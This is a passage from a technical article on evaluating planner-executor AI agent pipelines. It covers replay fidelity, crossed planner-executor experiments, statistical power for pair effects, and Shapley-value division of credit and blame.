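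Resampling one step also resamples every step after it, which makes it hard to tell which step made the difference. Suppose a run has three steps: the planner's instruction, the executor's reading of a figure and the executor's report. Resampling from the instruction fixes 40% of failed runs, resampling from the reading also fixes 40%, and resampling from the report fixes none. Resampling from the instruction helped only because it gave the executor another chance to read the figure, though the 40% could be mistaken for evidence that the instruction was at fault.

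Shah therefore selects the last step at which redrawing still has a clear effect, here the reading, and calls it the point of commitment. Comparing neighbouring steps gives the same answer and also provides a control, because redrawing from the reading keeps the original instruction and varies only the steps after it. Just as many runs succeed this way as when the instruction is redrawn too, so this instruction was no worse than the ones the planner usually gives.

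When used to divide blame, the rule will tend to select executors, because it identifies the last chance to save the run and executors usually act after planners. Searching for the earliest decisive error has the opposite bias.

Redrawing also misses mistakes that a model always makes. If a planner names the wrong year's report every time, redrawing that step will show no effect. For such cases, Shah's software can force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model from a chosen step. Forcing a corrected instruction tests the plan, and switching only the executor's model tests the execution.

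The evidence for the method is thin. Shah tested it on small artificial models of a run, where the cause was known in advance. In a three-step model, it correctly found that the middle step decided the outcome. The demonstrations use simulated tools, and the method doesn't cover real tools with side effects, such as sending a payment.

### When a replay can be trusted

All these methods assume that the restored state matches the original one. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tests this assumption with a scripted agent in a simulated environment, so that no language model can add variation. The experiments used 24 saved states and tools set to fail at random, in 5% of calls in one test and 20% in another.

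The restored snapshots matched the originals on every content check, and the programs started with the same random seed. Even so, the restored runs diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher rate.

The cause was that the snapshots did not include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. The seed determines the sequence, and the position depends on how many numbers the program has already used. The restored program started at the wrong place in the sequence, so the tools failed at different moments. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position as well, all 24 runs matched.

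Comparing restored copies with one another would not have revealed the problem. In all 24 cases, five restored copies of the same state agreed because they all started from the same wrong position. The evaluator has to compare a restored run with the live run, or with a run rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions from the beginning.

Final grades would not have revealed it either. They never changed, because the scripted agent retried until its tools worked. A language model might give up after a failed call or try another approach, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure that.

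Comparing the changed and unchanged reruns is still fair if both start from the same faulty copy of the original run's state. The comparison shows what the change does in the restored state, which may differ from the state in which the original run failed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that none of the replay methods they reviewed, including DoVer and Causal Agent Replay, reports how closely its restored runs match the originals.

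How often a replay succeeds also depends on what must match the original run. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They first used the declared settings, then reset the random-number generator before every interaction.

| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset each time |
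|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test results | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test results only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most mismatches under the declared settings were in the printed expiry details of login tokens. A live agent might react to these differences, even though they look harmless.

Two reconstructions can also pass all three checks and still behave differently later. In one case, the latest login token matched an earlier one in one copy but not in the other. On both copies, Liu and Lu ran a short program that logged out with the latest token and then tried to change a playlist with the earlier one. One copy accepted the change and the other refused it. If that had happened after a corrected instruction, an evaluator might have blamed the executor for the refusal.

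Another approach is to replay the recorded model and tool responses to the agents up to the suspect step, stopping if any request differs from the original. Luan and colleagues did this, and every reused step matched. The same failure then recurred in 81% of attempts, compared with 68% when they restarted the task from the beginning. Some of the remaining variation came from outside the pipeline. In one run, a request to Wikipedia had originally succeeded but hit a rate limit during the replay.

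### What to report when exact replay is impossible

Exact replay is often impossible with models that run on a provider's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one such model, and none of the four repeated calls they could compare gave the same response. On a system they controlled, all 34 repeated calls gave the same response. Four calls is a very small sample, but it shows that a fixed seed does not guarantee identical responses from a hosted model.

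An evaluator can still compare success rates, as in the example with 20 reruns per condition. The report should then include:

- **The restored state.** List what the evaluator restored, what was left out, and which tool results came from the recording rather than from live calls.
- **The match with the original runs.** Say what the evaluator compared, such as outputs, databases or final results, and how often it agreed. Count restorations that crashed or never finished separately, because their outcome is unknown.
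- **The effect of restoring.** Across many saved points, compare the success rate of runs that continued without interruption with that of unchanged restored runs. Fix the largest acceptable difference beforehand. This check has to include successful runs, because among failures alone the uninterrupted success rate is zero by definition.
- **The reruns.** For each condition, give the starting point, the number of reruns, the successes and an interval for the difference from the unchanged reruns. Include the model versions and dates, since providers can change a model between one condition and the next. Running the conditions in alternation reduces that risk.

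Some runs can't be restarted from the middle, for example because the executor has already sent an email or paid a supplier. The evaluator can simulate the tools for those steps, or rerun the whole task from the start in a test environment with a different planner or executor.

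## Swapping planners and executors in a crossed experiment

A replay shows whether one correction would have helped one run. A team deciding which models to use needs to know how a different planner or executor would perform across all its tasks. The most direct way to find out is a crossed experiment, in which every planner works with every executor on the same tasks. The experiment also measures the pair effect.

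### The design

1. **Choose the components.** Take at least two planners and two executors, including the current pair and alternatives that the team would seriously consider.
2. **Hold everything else fixed.** Give every pairing the same prompts, tools, starting states and limits on steps. *Ego2World* (2026), which compares six planners with one shared executor on simulated kitchen tasks, also fixes the task order and converts each planner's messages into a common format before the executor reads them.
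3. **Decide how to count broken runs.** In *Ego2World*, a run that doesn't finish is a failure. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*, instead dropped four of 144 runs that failed a validity check. In a crossed experiment, dropping such runs would flatter any pairing that often breaks.
4. **Run every pairing on the same tasks, several times.** Alternate the pairings, as with the conditions of a replay. He and colleagues ran each of their 144 combinations once, which gives no direct measure of how much a repeat would differ.
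5. **Compare task by task.** Subtract one pairing's result from another's on the same task before averaging, so that the difficulty of the task cancels out.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) applies the last step to plans. In 265 matched comparisons with four models, a real plan raised success by 7.17 points over a sham plan. The comparisons covered only 23 tasks, so the confidence intervals treat the task, not the run, as the independent unit.

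The limit on rounds between planner and executor can matter as much as the choice of model. When *PEAR* allowed more rounds, GPT-5 mini planning for GPT-5 nano rose from 72% to 82%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro in both roles fell from 64% to 55%. Any effect measured in a crossed experiment therefore holds for the limit used.

### Three effects

The smallest crossed experiment has a strong and a weak planner and a strong and a weak executor. Let *y*₁₁ be the success rate with both strong, *y*₁₀ with only the planner strong, *y*₀₁ with only the executor strong, and *y*₀₀ with both weak. Then:

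- Planner effect = ½ [(*y*₁₀ − *y*₀₀) + (*y*₁₁ − *y*₀₁)]
- Executor effect = ½ [(*y*₀₁ − *y*₀₀) + (*y*₁₁ − *y*₁₀)]
- Pair effect = (*y*₁₁ − *y*₀₁) − (*y*₁₀ − *y*₀₀)

The planner effect is the average gain from a better planner, and the executor effect is the average gain from a better executor. The pair effect is how much the gain from a better planner increases when the executor is also better. Swapping the planner and executor in the formula gives the same number.

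*PEAR* reports scores for several such squares on 84 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, each run five times. In this one, Gemini 2.5 Flash is the strong model and Gemini 2.0 Flash is the weak one.

| Success rate (%) | Executor: 2.0 Flash | Executor: 2.5 Flash | Gain from the better executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner: 2.0 Flash | 29.60 | 33.81 | 4.21 |
| Planner: 2.5 Flash | 40.84 | 64.37 | 23.53 |
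| Gain from the better planner | 11.24 | 30.56 | **19.32** |

The planner effect is 20.90 points, the executor effect is 13.87 and the pair effect is 19.32. Upgrading both components gains 34.77 points, more than half of which requires both upgrades together. The planner and executor effects are averages that each include half of the pair effect, which is one way to divide it and the one the Shapley value uses. A team with the weak pair that upgraded only its executor would gain about four points and might wrongly conclude that execution hardly matters.

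If planner and executor ability simply multiplied, as in the formula *p* × *e*, there would still be some pair effect, but the strong pair would score only 40.84 × 33.81 / 29.60 = 46.65%. It actually scored 64.37%.

The fuller formula, *p* × *e* + (1 − *p*) × *r*, suggests what else may be happening. Turning an unsound plan into a sound one is worth *e* − *r*, the difference between the executor's success rates on the two kinds of plan. If *p* rises from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the pair effect is

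(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × [(*e*₁ − *r*₁) − (*e*₀ − *r*₀)],

where the subscript 1 marks the stronger executor and 0 the weaker one. Suppose a better planner raises the share of sound plans from 50% to 80%, and the weak executor completes 60% of sound plans and 10% of unsound ones. The better planner is then worth 15 points. With an executor that completes 90% and 10%, it is worth 24 points, a pair effect of +9. With one that completes 70% and 50%, it is worth only 6, a pair effect of −9. A positive pair effect means that the better executor makes more of good plans, and a negative one that it rescues more bad ones.

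*PEAR*'s prompt requires the executor to carry out the steps exactly in order and never skip one, so the executor has little chance to correct a bad plan. This probably makes the planner look more important than it would if the executor could depart from the plan.

### When the differences may be noise

Two other squares from the same table look quite different. The larger model counts as the strong one in the GPT-5 square, and R1 does in the DeepSeek square.

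| Strong and weak model | Both strong | Strong planner only | Strong executor only | Both weak | Planner effect | Executor effect | Pair effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 and 2.0 Flash | 64.37 | 40.84 | 33.81 | 29.60 | +20.9 | +13.9 | +19.3 |
| GPT-5 mini and nano | 70.19 | 71.78 | 48.68 | 57.70 | +17.8 | −5.3 | +7.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 and V3 | 78.95 | 75.00 | 78.14 | 76.16 | −0.2 | +3.0 | +2.0 |

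In the GPT-5 square, the larger executor lowered the score with both planners, by 9 points when nano was the planner. In the DeepSeek square, the choice of model for either role hardly affected the score.

Whether these results are more than luck depends on what the ± figure beside each score means. The paper calls it a standard error where it describes the experiment and a standard deviation under the chart. The standard deviation measures how much single runs vary. Dividing it by √5, or about 2.24, for the five runs gives the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of their average. An interval for the pair effect extends 1.96 times the square root of the sum of the four squared standard errors on either side of the estimate.

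| Pair effect | 95% interval if ± is a standard error | 95% interval if ± is a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, +19.3 | 4.4 to 34.2 | 12.7 to 26.0 |
| GPT-5, +7.4 | −4.9 to 19.8 | 1.9 to 13.0 |
| DeepSeek, +2.0 | −8.4 to 12.3 | −2.7 to 6.6 |

The Gemini result holds either way, and the DeepSeek result is compatible with zero either way. The GPT-5 result changes from inconclusive to fairly clear, as does the finding that the larger GPT-5 executor is worse on average.

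The ± figures are probably standard deviations rather than standard errors. If 84 tasks succeed or fail independently, the score of a single run can have a standard deviation of at most about six points. If the strong Gemini pair's ± of 3.80 were a standard error, single runs would have a standard deviation of 8.5 points. Only something that affected whole runs at once, such as an outage, could easily produce that.

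Even the narrower intervals cover only the luck of rerunning these particular 84 tasks. Another set of tasks could have a different pair effect.

### Crossed results from 2026

Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the largest newer experiment, reported in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*. They tested all 16 pairings of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.1, along with some smaller open models, on five benchmarks. All pairings used the same tools and the same two prompts.

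Which role mattered more depended on the task. Replacing Qwen3.5-4B with the larger Qwen3.5-27B on MedAgentBench, a set of tasks with medical records, gave a planner effect of 29 points and an executor effect of 3. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, the same change gave a planner effect of −6 and an executor effect of 34. So the published disagreement over whether planners or executors matter more may come largely from the choice of tasks.

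The pair effects also vary, even on a single benchmark. These four squares are from SWE-bench Lite, a set of software bugs to repair, and their pair effects are calculated from the published scores.

| Weak and strong model | Both weak | Strong planner only | Strong executor only | Both strong | Pair effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B and 120B | 8.1 | 14.6 | 6.8 | 25.8 | +12.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B and 27B | 28.2 | 40.3 | 19.8 | 47.6 | +15.7 |
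| MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.1 | 20.2 | 54.7 | 52.0 | 68.0 | −18.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 and GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | 76.2 | 48.1 | 68.2 | −35.9 |

One good component was of limited use without the other in the small open models, but it made up for much of the other's weakness in the stronger commercial models. One possible reason is that a strong executor can work around a poor plan. Jiang and colleagues encourage this by instructing the executor in its prompt to try another tool when one fails.

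In a table with more than two planners or executors, each cell has a pair effect, which is the cell's score minus its row and column averages, plus the average of the whole table. Across the 16 pairings on SWE-bench Lite, differences between planners account for 38% of the variation, differences between executors for 12%, and pair effects, including noise, for the remaining 50%.

It is hard to say how much of that half is noise. The paper describes its ± figures of two to three points as both 95% intervals and standard deviations, and they look too small to be either. The commercial models' MedAgentBench scores are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests 60 tasks with one attempt each. A score of 80% on 60 tasks has a 95% interval of about ten points on either side.

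On SWE-bench Lite, every score with GLM-5.1 as executor is a multiple of 4%, as it would be with 25 tasks, but other scores, such as 76.2%, can't come from 25 tasks. The pairings therefore seem to have been scored on different numbers of tasks. If so, the difference between two cells may partly come from their tasks, and the −18.5 in the table could well be due to chance.

In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) crossed planners and executors of different sizes from the Qwen3 family on 165 GAIA questions. When the 8B planner answered without explicit reasoning, the system scored 7.9% with 1.7B executors and 13.3% with 32B ones. With the planner's reasoning switched on, the scores were 23.0% and 23.6%, a difference of one question.

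Żywot and colleagues conclude that the planner limits such systems. But the reasoning planner also made fewer tool calls, averaging 1.1 per question across their benchmarks instead of 2.7. Executor size may have stopped mattering partly because the executors had less to do.

### Planners tuned to their executors

A planner can work well with the executors it was developed for but only moderately well with others. In *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, Wu and Lu (2026) tested Conductor, a planner trained with reinforcement learning to write subtasks and assign each one to a specific executor. They then replaced all the executors without retraining the planner.

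| Average score | Executors used in training | Unseen executors |
|---|---|---|
| Conductor | 44.0 | 40.9 |
| Untuned general-purpose planner | 36.6 | 40.5 |
| Best executor alone | 39.2 | 40.8 |

The new executors were slightly better on their own, yet Conductor's score fell, and its lead over the untuned planner shrank from 7.4 points to 0.4. That is a pair effect of 7 points, although the comparison is imperfect because the untuned planner used a separate program to choose its executors. Wu and Lu's own planner, which never learns the executors' identities, lost only 1.3 points. Tests of a trained planner should include at least one set of executors that was not used in its training.

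A planner may suit an executor without deliberate tuning. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) gave plans from different models to one 30-billion-parameter executor working on 500 software issues. The executor solved 42.8% of the issues without a plan, 54.2% with plans from Claude Opus 4.5 and 57.8% with plans from Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Opus is the more capable model. They suggest that Sonnet's plans may be more explicit and so easier for a small executor to follow.

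With only one executor, the experiment cannot distinguish plans that suit this executor from plans that are better for executors in general. The gap is also only 18 issues, with one attempt per issue, so it may be due to chance.

A two-by-two comparison of older Claude models in *PEAR* offers some support for the idea that the fit between planner and executor matters. Sonnet 4 was a better planner than Opus 4.1 only when Sonnet 4 was also the executor. In that case, Sonnet 4's plans led to 84.9% success and Opus 4.1's to 80.6%. With Sonnet 3.7 as executor, the two planners were about level, at 79.3% for Sonnet 4 and 80.0% for Opus 4.1.

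### Swaps that change more than the model

Changing the model can also change the message format. In Thangarajah and colleagues' tests, one model solved 44.2% of issues in the Claude Code scaffold but 8.4% in the OpenCode scaffold, because OpenCode could not parse the model's tool-call format. In a crossed experiment, a fault like this looks like a very poor executor, or like a large pair effect if it occurs with only one planner.

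GLM-5.1 as planner with Qwen3.5-27B as executor scored a suspicious 28.4% on MCP-Atlas, a set of tool-use tasks. Every other pairing with GLM-5.1 as planner scored at least 65%, and every other pairing with Qwen3.5-27B as executor scored at least 62%. Before attributing such a result to a poor fit between the models, the evaluator should read some traces and count the malformed calls.

Some scaffolds also switch models automatically. Claude Code may send simple internal jobs to a smaller model unless the user fixes a single model for all jobs. Thangarajah and colleagues ran both settings, and Opus's plans did slightly better with the default (56.0%) than with a single fixed model (54.2%).

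Costs also change, mostly with the executor, which typically cost about six times as much per task as the planner in Jiang and colleagues' runs. A fixed spending limit would cut off an expensive executor early, while a fixed number of steps would let it cost more. Work by He and colleagues treats cost and time as results to report alongside quality, which avoids the need for one limit that is fair to every model.

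Jiang and colleagues' main measure, "synergy", differs from the pair effect because it accounts for cost. It compares a mixed team with a blend of the two single-model teams at the same cost. GPT-5.4 planning for MiniMax-M2.7 on SWE-bench Lite has a synergy of +44 points, although the square has a pair effect of −35.9. Both figures reflect how well the mixed teams did compared with the single-model ones. The synergy falls to +8 when the mixed team is compared with the best single-model team of any kind at that cost.

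### Scores near the ceiling

On MedAgentBench, four of the 16 commercial pairings tied at 93.3%. With MiniMax-M2.7 as executor, Claude's plans scored 93.3% and GPT-5.4's scored 76.7%. With GLM-5.1 as executor, both planners reached 93.3%. The pair effect is −16.6 points, which seems to show that GLM-5.1 makes up for GPT-5.4's weaker plans. But if no pairing can solve the remaining tasks, Claude's better plans could not have raised GLM-5.1's score above 93.3%.

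The opposite problem occurs when scores are near zero. If both components are too weak for almost every task, improving only one changes the score little, and the pair effect comes out positive. The GPT-OSS models start from 8.1%, so their pair effect of +12.5 may be partly due to this. Tasks on which the pairings score between about 20% and 80% are the most informative.

### How many runs a pair effect needs

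An experiment may find no difference between planners because it was too small to detect one. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) compares four planners that share one executor in 32 games of Risk and finds their results close to equal. Head to head, Claude beat Kimi nine games to seven. That score is compatible with a true winning rate for Claude of anywhere from 33% to 77%, so planning might matter a great deal in this game even though the experiment did not detect it.

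Pair effects need larger experiments than planner or executor effects. If each pairing has *n* independent runs and *s* is a typical success rate, the standard errors are:

- Planner or executor effect: √[*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*]
- Pair effect: 2 × √[*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*]

The planner effect is the average of two differences, which reduces the noise, while the pair effect is one difference minus the other, which increases it. The pair effect's standard error is therefore twice as large, so detecting a pair effect takes four times as many runs as detecting a planner effect of the same size. If the pair effect is half as large as the planner effect, it takes sixteen times as many. The table assumes success rates around 50% and an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level.

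| Size of the effect | Runs per pairing, planner or executor effect | Runs per pairing, pair effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 49 | 196 |
| 10 points | 196 | 784 |
| 5 points | 784 | 3,136 |

A two-by-two experiment has four pairings, so detecting a pair effect of 10 points takes 3,136 runs in total.

Comparing results task by task reduces these numbers, but only if there are enough tasks. Let *T* be the number of tasks, *m* the number of repeats of each pairing on each task, *v* the variance between repeats, and *w* the variance of the true pair effect from task to task. The standard error of the pair effect is then

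√[(*w* + 4*v*/*m*) / *T*].

More repeats shrink only the second term. If *w* is 0.16 and *v* is 0.10, detecting a pair effect of 10 points takes about 440 tasks with one run of each pairing, for a total of 1,760 runs. With five repeats, it takes about 190 tasks but 3,800 runs. With fewer than about 125 tasks, no number of repeats is enough. Under the same assumptions, an experiment of *PEAR*'s size, with 84 tasks and five repeats, could reliably detect only pair effects of about 15 points or more.

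It is therefore best to use a few repeats to measure the noise and the rest of the budget for new tasks. More components also require more runs. Ten planners and ten executors make 100 pairings, so a team with that many usually has to work from records that lack most of the pairings.

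## Dividing the credit with the Shapley value

In the crossed experiment with Gemini models, replacing both weak components raised the success rate by 34.77 points, from 29.60% to 64.37%. The planner's share of this gain depends on which component is replaced first, because the share of the one replaced second includes the entire pair effect of 19.32 points.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game, averages over the possible orders:

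| Order of replacement | Planner | Executor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner first | 11.24 | 23.53 | 34.77 |
| Executor first | 30.56 | 4.21 | 34.77 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20.90 | 13.87 | 34.77 |

### The formula and its conditions

Suppose a system has *n* components, each of which can be either the one under test or a reference component. Let *S* be any set of components, and let *v*(*S*) be the success rate when the components in *S* are the tested ones and all the others are references. The Shapley value of component *i* is

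φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*. The second bracket is what *i* adds to the components in *S*. The first is the share of all *n*! orders in which exactly those components come before *i*. With a planner P and an executor E, both weights are ½, so the planner's value is

φ_P = ½ [*v*(P) − *v*(∅)] + ½ [*v*(PE) − *v*(E)].

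This equals the planner's gain on its own plus half the pair effect, or 11.24 + 9.66.

According to a theorem that Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, restate and prove for agents that act in sequence, only the Shapley value meets three conditions:

- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the total.
- **Symmetry.** Two components that add the same amount to every set of other components get the same share.
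- **Contribution monotonicity.** A component's share depends only on what it adds to each set, and larger additions never lower it.

By symmetry, each component gets half of the pair effect, since both are equally indispensable to those 19.32 points. This split is a fairness convention that no experiment could confirm or refute, so an evaluator should report the pair effect next to the two shares. Readers who prefer another split can then calculate their own.

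### Uncertain shares and negative shares

Each share is calculated by adding and subtracting four measured scores and halving the result, so its standard error is half the square root of the sum of the scores' squared standard errors. The ± figures in *PEAR* are probably standard deviations, in which case the 95% intervals are 17.6–24.2 for the planner's share and 10.5–17.2 for the executor's. If they are standard errors, the intervals widen to 13.5–28.3 and 6.4–21.3.

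Comparing these intervals is a poor way to decide which component deserves more, because both shares come from the same four scores. It is better to subtract one share from the other. The scores with both components weak and both strong then cancel, leaving

φ_P − φ_E = *v*(P) − *v*(E) = 40.84 − 33.81 = 7.03.

The interval for this difference is 2.3 to 11.8 on the first reading of the ± figures and −3.5 to 17.6 on the second. An evaluator who only wants to know which of two components contributes more can devote every run to the two mixed pairings.

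A share can also be negative. In the GPT-5 square, the larger executor lowered the score with both planners, so its Shapley value is −5.3. The planner's is +17.8, and the two add up to the total gain of 12.5.

The −5.3 means that, averaged over the two orders, the larger executor did worse than the smaller one it replaced. It doesn't mean that the pipeline would be better off without an executor, or that most of the executor's work was bad. Percentages are misleading when a share is negative, since here the planner would get 142% of the gain and the executor −42%. The interval for the executor's share is −8.1 to −2.5 if the ± figures are standard deviations, but −11.5 to 0.9 if they are standard errors.

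Negative shares are common in CapaBench, a benchmark from *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) with four modules: planning, reasoning, action and reflection. The reference for each module was Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The researchers replaced it with a tested model in all 16 combinations of modules and calculated Shapley values from the success rates. GLM-4-air's share as the planning module was +10.6 points in online shopping and −19.5 in ticket ordering. A component with a negative share on one set of tasks may therefore have a positive share on another.

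### Leaving one component out

Leave-one-out credit takes less computation. It is the drop in the success rate when one component of the complete system is replaced and the others are kept. In the Gemini square, the planner's credit is 30.56 points and the executor's is 23.53. These add up to 54.09, which is 19.32 more than the total to be divided, because both credits include the whole pair effect.

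When the pair effect is negative, leave-one-out credits add up to less than the total gain. In the earlier software-repair square with MiniMax-M2.7 and GPT-5.4, using GPT-5.4 in both roles raised the score by 48.0 points.

| Component | Leave-one-out credit | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 as planner | 20.1 | 38.1 |
| GPT-5.4 as executor | −8.0 | 9.9 |
| Sum | 12.1 | 48.0 |

The executor's credit is negative under one rule and positive under the other because the rules consider different starting setups. The −8.0 applies to a team that already has GPT-5.4 as its planner, which gains nothing from also using it as the executor. The Shapley value also counts the 27.9 points that a team with MiniMax in both roles would gain from a better executor.

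Triantafyllou and colleagues demonstrate both errors in a simulation with four agents. At each step, every agent chooses an upper or a lower path, and the team is rewarded only if enough agents choose the lower one. All four always choose the upper. If the team needs only one agent on the lower path, each agent could have prevented the loss alone. Each is therefore blamed for the full loss, and the total blame is four times the loss. If the team needs two, no agent could have helped alone, so all four get zero blame. With the Shapley value, the total blame equals the loss in both cases.

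With two components, however, leave-one-out credit ranks them in the same order as the Shapley value, with the same gap (30.56 − 23.53 = 7.03). The credits differ only in size and sometimes in sign. With more components the rankings can diverge, though *Agents that Matter* (2026) reports that leave-one-out finds bottleneck agents as well as methods that try many combinations, with a fraction of the computation. This result doesn't show that leave-one-out credit is suitable for dividing a gain, because finding the bottleneck requires only a ranking.

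Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn from a shared reward, has used the same idea for much longer. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, mention two techniques. A difference reward gives each agent

*D*ᵢ = *G*(what all agents did) − *G*(the same, with agent *i*'s part removed or set to a default),

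where *G* is the team's reward. This is leave-one-out credit for a single episode. The other technique, a method called COMA, has no fixed default. A trained network, the critic, predicts the reward for each action the agent could have taken. COMA averages those predictions, weighted by how likely the agent was to choose each action, and subtracts the average from the prediction for the action it did take. An agent then gets credit for doing better than it usually does in that situation. A planner that always makes the same mistake would get neither credit nor blame for it.

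### What stands in for the missing component

The formula requires the system's success rate without its planner, but a pipeline may not run at all without one. If neither the planner nor the executor can succeed without the other, the Shapley value gives each half the credit. When the pipeline succeeds 60% of the time, each gets 30 percentage points, however good or bad either one is.

*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-player game with this structure. One player loses 1 point by pulling a lever, which lets the other leave through a door and collect 10. Neither can earn anything alone, so each gets 4.5 of the 9 points they make together. This equal split is a sensible way to share a payment, since both players were necessary, but it would be useless for deciding which of them to replace.

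Replacing the planner with a weaker one solves this problem, as in the Gemini square. For single runs, Yang, Mallick and colleagues propose a form of replacement that needs less computation. The system replays the original run up to the first turn of the agent being replaced, then a baseline takes that agent's place while the others generate new responses. This saves little for a planner, whose first turn is usually the start of the run. *Agent That Matters*, apparently an earlier version of *Agents that Matter*, found that asking the model to imagine an agent was absent failed to reproduce the effect of actually removing it and used considerably more tokens.

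The result depends on which reference component is used. Yang, Huang and colleagues tested how much by repeating their robot-cooperation tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the reference instead of Llama 3 8B, and counting how many pairs of tested models kept the same order.

| Module | Pairs in the same order under both references |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | 91.67% |
| Action | 86.11% |
| Planning | 72.22% |
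| Reflection | 58.33% |

By chance, half the pairs would keep their order. For planning, more than a quarter of the comparisons between planners reversed when the reference changed. Yang, Huang and colleagues conclude that the rankings are largely stable and give an overall figure of 85.18%, but the four figures average only 77%. Some reversals may be noise, since several planning modules differed only slightly. A team can avoid most of this problem by using as its reference the component it would otherwise deploy, because the answer then at least concerns a choice the team faces.

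High shares also don't guarantee that modules will work well together. For each task, Yang, Huang and colleagues assembled an agent from the modules with the best Shapley values. In online shopping it reached 43.3%, compared with 37.5% for the best single model. In mathematics it reached 83.8%, while Qwen2.5-32B in all four roles reached 86.6%. That difference could be chance, but such results are also to be expected because the experiment tested each module only alongside modules from the same model or from Llama. Its Shapley value therefore didn't measure how it would work with a third model.

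### Dividing blame instead of credit

To divide blame, the evaluator starts with the current planner and executor and replaces them with perfect ones. In the invented example of the company accounts, a perfect planner would prevent 34 of the 40 failures and a perfect executor would prevent 30. Both figures include the 24 failures that either replacement alone would prevent.

| Order of repair | Planner's blame | Executor's blame |
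|---|---|---|
| Planner first | 34 | 6 |
| Executor first | 10 | 30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 22 | 18 |

The two orders arguably don't deserve equal weight, because planning comes before execution. The asymmetric Shapley value allows unequal weights. If *w* is the weight on orders with the planner first, the planner's blame is 34*w* + 10(1 − *w*). With *w* = 1 it is 34, the same as under the rule that blames the earliest decisive error, so that rule amounts to a Shapley value that ignores the order with the executor first.

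The objection confuses the order in which the components run with the order in which a team could replace them. The planner acts first in a run, but the formula uses replacement orders, and a team can start with the executor. Unequal weights make sense when the real order of repair is known. If a team will certainly improve its planner this month and its executor next year, the planner-first row is the right forecast. It is also easy to misjudge which way the credit will move. In the Gemini square, putting the planner first cuts its credit from 20.90 to 11.24, because the component that comes second gets the credit for the pair effect.

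A less obvious problem is that an agent's Shapley blame can rise when it improves. Suppose the planner learns to work around the executor's poor reading of scans. The pair's score rises from 60 to 65, but the workaround is clumsy, and with a perfect executor the score would now be 80 instead of 90. A perfect planner would still reach 94 with the current executor, and two perfect components would still reach 100. The planner's blame is half of what perfecting it first would add, plus half of what perfecting it second would add:

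- Before: ½ [(94 − 60) + (100 − 90)] = 22
- After: ½ [(94 − 65) + (100 − 80)] = 24.5

The planner has made the team better but gets more blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues observed this in a simulation where two agents steer the same figure across a grid, and the second can override the first at a penalty. The second agent performed best when it accurately estimated the first agent's mistakes, but its Shapley blame was lower when its estimate was less accurate. They also proved that no rule can avoid this problem while distributing the whole loss, treating equal agents equally and giving no blame to agents that make no difference.

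Their alternative, average participation, takes the improvement that each group of agents could achieve, splits it equally among the members who can make any difference, and averages over the groups. In the invented case, the planner's blame is ⅓ × (34 + 40/2) = 18 before the change and ⅓ × (29 + 35/2) = 15.5 after it, so it now falls as it should. However, the method doesn't distribute the whole loss, and about 5 of the original 40 failures are assigned to no agent. It is a better rule than the Shapley value if a team rewards or trains a planner according to its blame, but for a one-off diagnosis, the Shapley value's complete division is easier to explain.

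Assigning blame also requires an estimate of how the agents behave. Triantafyllou and colleagues found that putting a best guess into the formula typically blamed an agent too much, and that the excess grew with the uncertainty. They suggest reporting the lowest blame consistent with the data, which protects each agent from excess blame but leaves more of the loss unexplained.

Even a well-estimated share is an average, so it can't identify which agent caused a single failure. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) treats responsibility for a particular event separately from average performance. Yang, Mallick and colleagues use Shapley values only for successful runs. A failed run leaves no score to divide, so they search it for the first error instead.

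Replays can partly bridge the gap. In the earlier replay example, reruns of one failed run succeeded 15% of the time with no changes, 60% with a corrected plan and 25% with a better executor. If reruns with both changes succeeded 80% of the time, the Shapley value would credit the corrected plan with 50 of the 65 percentage points gained and the better executor with 15. These shares describe only the two repairs to this one run. Causal Agent Replay, the method that resamples decisions in a recorded run, also offers a Shapley estimate.

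### One planner and three executors

A pipeline with a planner and separate executors for web pages, files and code has four components. Each can be the tested version or the reference version, which makes 2⁴ = 16 configurations. With 100 tasks and five repeats, that is 8,000 runs. Running this many makes the shares fairly precise. If success rates are around 50% and the runs are independent, each share has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, not counting the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

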